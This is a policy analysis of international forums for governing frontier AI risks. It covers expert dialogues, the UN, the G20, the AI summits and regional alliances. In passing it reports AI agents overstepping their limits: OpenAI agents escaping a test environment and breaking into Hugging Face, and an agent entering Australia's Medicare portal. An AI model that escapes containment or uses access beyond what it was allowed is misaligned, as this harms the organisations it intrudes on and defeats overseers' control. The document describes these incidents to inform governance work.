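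Demand-side measures would give countries such as Brazil and South Africa some influence over companies they cannot regulate at home. These measures work best for products that someone has to sell. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal did not need access to the Australian market, so a procurement rule would not have kept it out. Australia could still have threatened to stop buying from its developer.

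The ICT4Peace Foundation reported that Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, described this common ground at the launch in Geneva on 6 July. He said governments share a concern about the four dangers introduced earlier, from cyberattack to loss of control, and all prefer evaluation before deployment. He argued that they can agree to treat models trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations as high-risk, and that they could keep a common register of dangerous incidents. On this basis the group proposes a global compact that would cover only extreme risks and leave the rest of national law unchanged.

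Some of these points describe what governments could accept rather than what they have accepted. The claim about evaluation fits US practice better than US law. The US government has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the June 2026 executive order on early access to models does not directly mention testing. A treaty that made tests compulsory would therefore require a new commitment from the US government.

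There are similar doubts about the compute threshold and the register. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced in November by a mostly Chinese writing team with contributors from several other countries, defines frontier AI by capability and deliberately sets no compute threshold. The team also examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some countries may have confidential channels that the team could not see, but a common register would at first have little to draw on from most of them.

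Governments can also agree on a list of dangers but disagree about which are most urgent. Before the Global Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government may therefore endorse a text on loss of control mainly to obtain the training and computing power that come with it. It could still be a reliable partner, as long as it receives them.

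The launch drew support from the heads of humanitarian and arms control organisations and from representatives of some African governments. *The essential convergence* (2026) carries a disclaimer that the views in it are not necessarily those of GCSP, the host. The comparison is useful for choosing subjects on which talks could start, but to find out whether two governments agree, a negotiator would have to ask both what they would do in the same case, such as a model that exceeds the compute threshold but fails no safety test.

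### How unofficial talks work

Experts in unofficial talks can try out several answers to such a question before any official has to give one. The organisers are usually think tanks or universities, and their choice of whom to invite largely determines what the talks can achieve.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels run the Forum for Cooperation on AI. According to Brookings, it brings together outside experts and officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It had held 29 dialogues by March 2026, on subjects from technical standards to the energy use of data centres. One covered the work of AI safety institutes, shortly before their international network first met in San Francisco. The Forum can help friendly governments align their policies, but it does not include China.

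The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing does cross that divide. Its participants have discussed AI and national security for seven years, even when relations between the United States and China were very poor. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue depends on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Both sides worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the two countries could stumble into a conflict neither wants.

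Before a meeting, organisers settle the agenda and circulate background papers. For the Forum's July 2026 session, they sent participants a guide to the summer's summits with five questions for discussion. Such preparation can also help official talks. Ryan Hass, another former US official in the Tsinghua dialogue, called the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Experts who have already argued over an agenda can warn their governments about such differences.

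The Forum meets under the Chatham House rule and publishes a summary afterwards. Edelman said that in the Tsinghua dialogue, governments keep "total deniability" and can take up an idea or drop it. Hass described meetings that seemed to make no progress, followed by sudden advances.

Some groups end with a joint statement. Participants negotiate its wording much as diplomats would, but they sign only for themselves. The Forum's organisers write its summary, so participants don't have to endorse it and it can record disagreement more easily. A signed statement carries more weight with the public because named experts from rival countries endorse it, but it usually omits anything one of them rejects.

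The last step is to get the ideas to officials. Some already attend the Forum. Former officials can brief their old colleagues, who, as Edelman pointed out, rarely have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of their own. People also carry ideas between talks and assessments. Scott Singer, who helped write the Safety Report, also convenes unofficial dialogues, according to the Carnegie Endowment's notice of the report by Singer and Munga (2026).

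### What became of the scientists' statements

Senior Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS lists four meetings that each produced a public statement. At Oxford in October 2023, the scientists called for global action on AI safety. Soon afterwards, governments at the Bletchley Park summit also called for cooperation on frontier risks, but Britain had planned that summit months before the scientists met.

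In Beijing in March 2024, the experts became more specific and proposed red lines. For example, AI systems should not help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve themselves without human approval. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. The timing suggests that the Beijing proposals influenced this promise, though Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023.

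The Beijing red lines reappear most clearly in the scientists' next statement, issued in Venice in September 2024. As Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains, they proposed that developers show national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. An international body would coordinate those authorities and could eventually help to enforce the rules, for instance by making market access depend on compliance. No body has that power today. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group turned to misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and again urged governments to cooperate. The four statements show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on fairly precise wording, but they have not led to a treaty.

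### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Supporters of unofficial talks often point to the Cold War. In 1957 scientists from both sides met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. Admirers of the conferences credit them with preparing several treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles.

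The reasoning behind that treaty was hard to accept at first, because a defence seems harmless. American strategists argued that a state able to shield its cities might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield. Two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented this argument at a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964, where the Soviet participants were sceptical. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it in 1967 when the American defence secretary explained it to him in person, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

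In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler credits the spread of arms control ideas to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and whose knowledge governments respect. In his account, American researchers worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s. Several then entered or advised the Kennedy administration, and the US government adopted much of their thinking. The ideas reached Soviet experts and leaders through Pugwash, other meetings, publications and official negotiations.

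Adler's study therefore supports a more modest claim about Pugwash than its admirers often make. The experts had most of their influence at home, where some held office, and the meetings abroad were one channel among several. A sceptic could explain the treaty without the experts. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, the US Senate saved the American programme by a single vote in 1969, and Moscow had reason to fear a race against American technology. These pressures explain why both governments wanted to save money and avoid a race, but they explain less well why both came to see defences as dangerous in themselves. Adler explains that change by tracing how the idea spread.

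The precedent fits AI imperfectly. Governments owned the missiles, but private companies build most frontier models, so experts who persuade a minister may still have to convince company executives. Eight years also passed between the Pugwash meeting in India and the ABM Treaty. At the rate the UN panel cites, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double 14 to 24 times in eight years.

### Selection bias and the proof of influence

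Agreement among experts at a meeting can be a poor guide to the opinions of those who did not attend. Suppose one expert in five favours strict limits on AI, and half of these would accept an invitation to talks on extreme risk, compared with one in twenty of the others. Supporters would then make up about 71% of those attending. The dialogues among senior scientists are open to this bias because their stated purpose is to reduce extreme risks, which will appeal less to people who doubt that the risks are real. A statement from such a meeting can still show that Chinese and American scientists who take the danger seriously want similar things, but not that White House officials who dismiss existential risk would agree. Organisers could reduce the bias by inviting known sceptics and publishing their dissent.

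Influence is difficult to prove for a different reason. Confidentiality lets officials borrow ideas without revealing where they came from, and participants have an interest in claiming credit. A government that adopts a proposal soon after a meeting may already have been moving towards it, as Anthropic was before the Beijing statement. A convincing case would need records of what officials thought beforehand, evidence that the idea reached them through the talks, and reason to believe they would not have found it elsewhere. Historians of Pugwash could use memoirs and archives released decades later. Organisers of today's talks could help future historians by keeping sealed minutes with an agreed date for opening them.

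The influence of public assessments is easier to trace. California's law on reporting AI incidents draws partly on the International AI Safety Report, and participants in the Forum's July discussion said that the report's three categories of risk now appear in Chinese AI law. Those participants are unnamed, but anyone can check their claim by comparing the Chinese law with the report.

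## Choosing a worldwide forum: the United Nations, the G20 and the AI summits

Only governments can adopt the rules that experts draft in private, and they have four main worldwide forums for doing so: the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN Security Council, the G20 group of large economies, and a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. These forums differ in who attends and how they decide, so a proposal that would fail in one may succeed in another.

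### Seven tests for a forum

When choosing a forum, it matters most whether the United States and China both attend. Companies in these two countries build most frontier models, so a rule on such models achieves little unless both governments accept it. It also matters whether the two governments come to negotiate or only to object.

Legitimacy is how willing others are to accept a decision, including states that had no part in it. It depends largely on who was included. The power to decide ranges from creating legal duties, to making political promises, to only recording a discussion. Speed includes both how soon members can meet in an emergency and how long they take to agree on a text.

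Secrecy matters because a government that describes an unrepaired software flaw at a public meeting also tells attackers about it. A forum also needs technical staff who can read an agent's activity log and tell ministers how worried to be. Continuity means that the same governments return to the same text the following year and that someone has kept the records.

These qualities often conflict. Suppose a forum decides by consensus and each member independently has a 98% chance of accepting a draft. The G20, with 21 members, would reach consensus about 65% of the time, and the UN, with 193, about 2% of the time. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so the true odds are better, but large forums still tend to agree on vaguer texts.

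### The UN Global Dialogue

In September 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a regular policy dialogue to accompany the scientific panel, and governments committed to both that month. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, according to CSIS. The United States did not block the resolution but stayed away from the launch a month later.

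Under the mandate quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, governments and others are to discuss cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions, so that AI serves development and narrows digital divides. The mandate doesn't include negotiating rules or cover military AI.

The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with safety as one of four themes. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026) gives the number of countries as 170. By either count, the Dialogue has a stronger claim to represent the world than any other AI forum.

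The session ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the diplomats Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, rather than a text that governments had negotiated. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI holds promise if countries build capacity and weigh its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits; governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, which makes the UN a useful place to meet.

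That list omits loss of control, weapons and incidents. Governments had put capacity-building ahead of safety in the written consultation before the session, which helps to explain the omission. Many poorer states would reply that capacity is part of safety, because a ministry without engineers can do little with a warning about a rogue agent. That is true, but it is a stronger reason to train people to handle incidents than to invest in AI generally.

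Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, and Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety discussions in Geneva. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The Dialogue cannot require this, so their immediate requests are smaller. They want the scientific panel's evidence to reach the Dialogue through a formal channel before its next session, in New York in May 2027. They ask the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD's principles, and to set up a trust fund so that poorer participants can attend. They also want a few countries to test AI products together under joint supervision, as financial regulators already do. The formal channel looks the most useful of these, since diplomats could then ask the scientists what a proposed rule would cover in practice.

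Another proposal from Geneva is a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. António Guterres leaves office as Secretary-General on 31 December 2026. Chatham House points out that a new Secretary-General could neglect the UN's own Dialogue but not abolish it, because it rests on a General Assembly resolution.

The Dialogue is unsuitable for handling an emergency. It meets once a year, in public, and 22 months passed between the original proposal and the first session. Its strengths are its wide membership, its link to the scientific panel and its regular schedule.

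### What the Security Council heard

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. Britain organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

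The high-level meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). France called it after a summer of incidents. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), the company's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

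Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Each company can slow down, but, as in a stag hunt, it has little reason to do so unless the others do too. Governments could change that by requiring licences for all of them at once.

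Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and fast, accurate incident reporting. He also wanted secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly found weaknesses. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

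Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's promises. Amodei also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying others of incidents that affect global security.

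Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the fullest account of these proposals, also covers those of Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. He wanted to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and warned against letting frightening stories drive policy. All four speakers therefore supported some form of incident reporting, including the head of the company whose agents had attacked another speaker's company. They differed more on what should happen before an incident, and only Bengio's proposed licence would clearly let a government stop a company from deploying a model.

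The governments were further apart. The five permanent members agreed that AI needs some control, but not on who should exercise it. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that talks on AI must not turn into global governance, as the Center on International Cooperation reports. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide how to keep AI under human control, with any talks held between governments and by consensus. France and Britain asked for stronger rules.

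### What the Council can order, and how the veto limits it

The UN Security Council has legal powers that no other forum on this list has. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can determine that a situation threatens international peace. It can then call for provisional measures (Article 40), impose sanctions and other non-military measures (Article 41), or authorise force (Article 42). Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions.

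If an AI agent spread through power grids on three continents, the UN Security Council could declare this a threat to peace, order the state where the agent runs to shut down the machines, and require every other state to block the agent's traffic. Governments would then have to use their own laws to order companies to carry out these measures.

The Charter does not define a threat to peace, so the Council could treat AI as one. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, although no state had attacked another. Liberia, one of the countries hit hardest, now has a seat on the Council, and its ambassador argued in September that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability falls within the Council's remit. France pointed out that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

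The Council can also make general rules. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could put Amodei's ban on AI-assisted biological weapons into effect everywhere without waiting for almost 200 parliaments to ratify a treaty. But only 15 of the UN's 191 members at the time voted on Resolution 1540, which bound them all, and some governments objected to the Council acting as a world legislature. Countries that already resent rules written by the powerful would object to an AI resolution for the same reason.

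A resolution of this kind needs nine votes in favour, with no permanent member voting against it, so a draft can fail by 14 votes to 1. If Australia had asked the Council to order the United States to suspend OpenAI's agents, the United States could have blocked the order alone, and China could do the same for its own companies. When the Council recommends a peaceful settlement of a dispute, the Charter requires the parties to abstain. But such a recommendation is not binding, and permanent members have often ignored the abstention rule.

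The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so the United States could not by itself have stopped the September meeting. An abstention does not count as a veto. Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The Assembly can recommend action, but it cannot oblige a state to shut down a data centre.

In practice, the Council cannot coerce a permanent member, because that member can veto the resolution, but it can help one. A government that has lost control of an AI system on its own territory may want other states to disconnect the system, and would then have reason to vote for the resolution. The Council could also act against a terrorist group that uses an AI model to make a pathogen, if no permanent member protects the group.

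The Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. It condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day and required all states to act against terrorist financing 16 days after that. Members can also talk in closed consultations, but 15 delegations, several of them rivals, are too many to trust with the details of an unrepaired flaw. The Council has no technical staff for AI, though it could in principle recruit some, as it did when it created its own weapons inspectors for Iraq in 1991. It meets all year, but its presidency changes every month, and AI tends to come up when the president chooses to raise it.

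### The G20

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, is represented through the EU. Members produce about 85% of the world's economic output, but most states have no seat of their own. The host can narrow the group further. President Trump said in November 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the 2026 summit.

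The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a text, much as a permanent member can in the Security Council. The texts it adopts are political promises and are not legally binding.

*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said before the September 2026 meeting of innovation ministers that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The United States bases its argument on national sovereignty. New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* reports that Kratsios had earlier urged governments to pursue "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant national systems built on American technology.

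G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and adopted a joint statement by consensus. It covers AI, research, intellectual property, workforce development and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026). RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี* adds that the statement warns against overly strict regulation of new technologies such as AI.

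China joined this consensus without giving up its own position. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, argued at the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards. The statement therefore shows that the two governments can accept common language about innovation, but it gives little indication of whether they could agree on how to respond to an incident.

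The American position also leaves room for shared decision principles, because these do not need a new oversight body. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that Washington was still talking with allies about coordinated responses to some national security threats. Drafters who want American support could describe their proposal as a way to coordinate such responses.

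G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, the Trump family's resort near Miami. Local experts expect AI to be a major topic (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). But the United States, as host, has pared back the agenda, and people familiar with the plans described the summit mainly as a setting for Trump to meet Xi Jinping (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). According to a 4 December report, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation (Volkov, 2026, *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026*).

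Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and has nearly the opposite aim. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain hopes to conclude these talks with a text called the Manchester Compact. As president, it can choose the agenda, call the meetings and circulate the first draft, but it cannot overrule the United States.

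The best argument for the G20 is its response to the 2008 financial crisis. Its leaders first met in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. By April 2009 they had agreed on a $1.1 trillion support programme and created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. They moved quickly because every member was losing money at once and the remedies were familiar. An AI disaster might create the same urgency, but governments do not yet have familiar remedies for one.

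The Financial Stability Board also provides expertise that the G20 otherwise lacks. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay report that its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers in 2026 that many financial institutions rely on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so an attack exploiting one weakness could spread rapidly among them. The G20 has no comparable body for frontier models in general. Leaders can speak privately at its summits, which helps political bargaining, but only for a day or two each year.

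### The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain started the AI summits in 2023 so that governments could discuss the most capable models directly with the companies that build them. Later hosts have invited more countries and changed the summits' focus.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main intergovernmental text | What it committed them to |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify shared frontier risks, develop national policies based on risk, and keep talking |
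| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | Promote AI that is accessible, open, trustworthy and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Cooperate voluntarily on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems |

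None of these texts is legally binding. The Seoul ministers came closest to a decision principle, because a threshold for severe risk could have triggered an agreed action. They hoped to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit, but the Paris text nine months later contained no thresholds. AI companies also made safety commitments at Seoul.

The summits moved away from frontier risk partly because of who attended. Bletchley had a small guest list and a single subject. As more developing countries joined, more participants wanted computing power, training and a share of the benefits, as they did at the Global Dialogue. Another reason is that France and India used the summits they hosted to attract AI investment, which is easier when the discussion is about opportunity.

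American politics pushed in the same direction. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said that Vice President JD Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The United States refused to sign the Paris text. Britain also declined, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later in New Delhi, the United States publicly rejected global governance but endorsed the declaration, apparently willing to sign a voluntary text about spreading AI.

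This history was a setback for agreement on AI threats because governments never finished the work on thresholds. Someone who cares mainly about access would still see it as progress, since the number of signatories nearly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi.

The summits are still useful because both leading AI powers have usually attended, along with the companies, and the International AI Safety Report grew out of them. A host can also arrange smaller private meetings. On the second day at Bletchley, Britain gathered friendly governments and companies, without China, to discuss testing models before release. But the summits have no secretariat, and each host chooses a new name and theme. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could put the unfinished thresholds back on the agenda but is not obliged to.

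### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

In November 2026, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, outside the main series of AI summits. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, particularly in the global South, and regional pools of shared AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power.

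The summit's Call to Action asks governments, companies and lenders to invest more in the South's AI capacity. This request again reflects the priorities of states that do not build frontier models. A bargain in which these states support safety rules in exchange for computing power would need the consent of the countries with most of the chips.

At the close of the summit on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to keep pressing governments for both.

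The deadline is very ambitious for the UN. The Global Dialogue is due to meet only once before November 2027, and creating it took almost two years. The General Assembly could still adopt a framework by vote, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel over American opposition. The framework could standardise definitions and reporting among willing states, but it could not make an American company report to them.

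A worldwide forum could build on strong political interest. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that September mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. However, a speech commits a government to little, and many of these were as much about access to AI as about its dangers.

### Which forum suits which task

Governments can divide this work among several forums. The Global Dialogue suits work on definitions and a common form for incident reports, because these benefit from wide acceptance and involve few secrets. The G20 and the AI summits are better suited to political promises that Washington and Beijing must both accept. A ban on terrorist use of AI, or an emergency request that no permanent member opposes, could go to the Security Council.

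If the work is split among forums, a company might face one definition of an incident from the Dialogue and another from the G20, and a reluctant government can always say that a proposal belongs in another forum. Sponsors could reduce these problems by using the same definitions in every forum. They would still need a smaller group for confidential technical warnings, because each of the four forums is too large, too public or too short of experts to exchange them safely.

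| Test | UN Global Dialogue | Security Council | G20 | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance by the United States and China | China supportive, United States opposed to a governing role | Both, permanently | Both | Usually both, but not always as signatories |
| Legitimacy | Highest: open to all 193 UN members | Strong in law, disputed because of the veto | Large economies, most states excluded | Growing, but hosts choose the guests |
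| Power to decide | Discussion only | Can bind all UN members, subject to the veto | Political promises by consensus | Political promises by those who sign |
| Speed | Slow: one session a year | Hours or days if no permanent member objects | Fast only in a shared crisis | Slow: roughly one summit a year |
| Secrecy | Very low | Moderate, in closed consultations | Moderate, among leaders | Low, apart from side meetings |
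| Technical staff | Scientific panel, but no incident team | None for AI, though it can create expert bodies | Financial experts only | No staff, but a link to the AI Safety Report |
| Continuity | Good: Assembly mandate, next session in May 2027 | Permanent body, irregular attention to AI | Agenda changes with each yearly presidency | Weak: name and theme change with the host |

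## Choosing an alliance or regional forum, and linking the blocs

Alliances already have the small, trusted circles that worldwide forums lack. NATO's members, for example, exchange classified information over secure networks, keep ambassadors at the same headquarters, and regularly rehearse crises together. A smaller group also agrees more easily. If each government has a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, as assumed earlier for the G20 and the UN, the seven G7 countries would reach consensus about 87% of the time and NATO's 32 members about 52% of the time.

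But an alliance leaves out its members' rivals. If a Chinese company's agent broke into European power grids, NATO's members could compare evidence within hours, but they would still need Beijing to stop the agent. Chinese officials could only guess what the 32 governments were planning.

Allies also cannot warn each other about incidents that none of their governments knows about. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, yet it learned of the Medicare portal break-in from OpenAI's email. An alliance channel would have helped only if OpenAI had told the US government first or American agencies had noticed the intrusion. So allies that promise to warn one another also need to require their own companies to report such incidents to them.

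| Grouping | Members | United States | China | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 (rich democracies) | 7 countries; the EU also takes part | Yes | No | Consensus |
| NATO | 32 | Yes | No | Consensus |
| European Union | 27 | No | No | Most laws need 55% of states with 65% of the population; foreign policy usually needs unanimity |
| Five Eyes | 5 | Yes | No | No voting rule; each government decides for itself |
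| African Union | 55 | No | No | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails |
| ASEAN (South-East Asia) | 11 | No | No | Consensus |
| APEC (Pacific rim) | 21 economies | Yes | Yes | Consensus, without legal force |
| BRICS (large emerging economies) | 10, or 11 with Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | Consensus |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (Eurasia) | 10 | No | Yes | Consensus |

### The G7, NATO, the European Union and the Five Eyes

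G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026 and gave frontier AI one paragraph in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the risks and opportunities, asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more. The paragraph contains no deadline and no rule for responding to an incident. Tanner and colleagues report that the discussions at Evian also covered incident sharing, but that the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers.

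The cyber expert group, which works on the financial sector, could still be useful. In 2024 it ran an exercise in which financial authorities responded to a large simulated cyberattack across G7 countries. It could run the same exercise with an AI agent as the attacker.

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a US directive that month that had shown allies how easily they could lose that access. It ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Access also matters after an incident, because investigators in the affected country may need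 to test the model that caused the harm.

At the summit, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules for AI. Canada agreed, and China was not invited, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). The G7 could probably write such rules faster than any worldwide forum, but Chinese developers would not be obliged to follow them.

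NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Under its principles, allies should be able to detect unintended behaviour in their own military systems and switch those systems off. The published summary contains no procedure for an incident caused by a company's AI agent. NATO is better prepared for the effects of such an incident. Its members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their mutual defence clause, and any ally that feels threatened can ask the others to consult. However, a military alliance is a poor place to handle an accident, because Russia or China may see its involvement as a threat.

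The European Union is the only one of these groupings that can give orders directly to an AI developer. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, but these are separate from the duties on powerful models. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally in another country, even if the model's agents are active on a German wiki.

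The EU could host a shared register of incidents and apply one rule in 27 countries. It is slower to make promises to non-members because any one member government can usually block a foreign policy decision. Members can also disagree about which partnerships to join. France initially opposed joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, before the Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026.

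The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Their cooperation grew out of a British-American intelligence agreement of 1946, and they have no voting council. Their cybersecurity agencies publish joint advice, including guidance from April 2024 on deploying AI systems and protecting them from attackers. The guidance does not commit the five governments to warn one another about AI incidents.

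They would still be well suited to secret technical warnings and to tracing an agent back to its operator. However, other countries might doubt findings based on intelligence they could not inspect. An intelligence agency may also prefer to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret so that it can use the flaw itself.

### African, Asian and Eurasian groupings

The African Union's ministers adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It presents AI mainly as a means of development. It also covers safety and security but sets out no emergency procedure, though the Union has bodies that could handle an emergency. Its Peace and Security Council has 15 elected members and no veto, so no single government could block it from acting on an AI threat. Its health agency, Africa CDC, declared a continental emergency over mpox in August 2024, a day before the World Health Organization declared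 a global one. The agency could do the same if someone used an AI model to make a pathogen.

ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. The extended guide recommends that companies set up ways to report incidents, but it does not set out governments' obligations to one another. ASEAN's leaders backed an AI safety network in October 2025, and the organisation already has a regional computer emergency response team in Singapore. These two could circulate warnings and test results, but any ASEAN member can block a common position.

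APEC is the only grouping in the table that includes both the United States and China. Its members are "economies" rather than states, which allows Taiwan, where most leading-edge chips are made, to take part. APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative in 2025 that covers growth, skills and infrastructure but not emergencies. China held the presidency in 2026 and planned a ministerial statement and an action initiative on AI for its July meetings, according to Tanner and colleagues. APEC's technical meetings could work on common forms and vocabulary for incident reports, since neither would require members to accept a new authority.

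BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance in July 2025. They put the United Nations at the centre of that governance and asked for a larger role for developing countries. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation asserted that all states have an equal right to develop and use AI, and called for joint work on AI's security risks. Neither text provides a procedure for an AI emergency. The Shanghai group has an anti-terrorism centre in Tashkent that could, in principle, share warnings about terrorists who use AI. BRICS has no permanent secretariat, so it is better suited to settling a common position before a UN meeting than to managing an incident.

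### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

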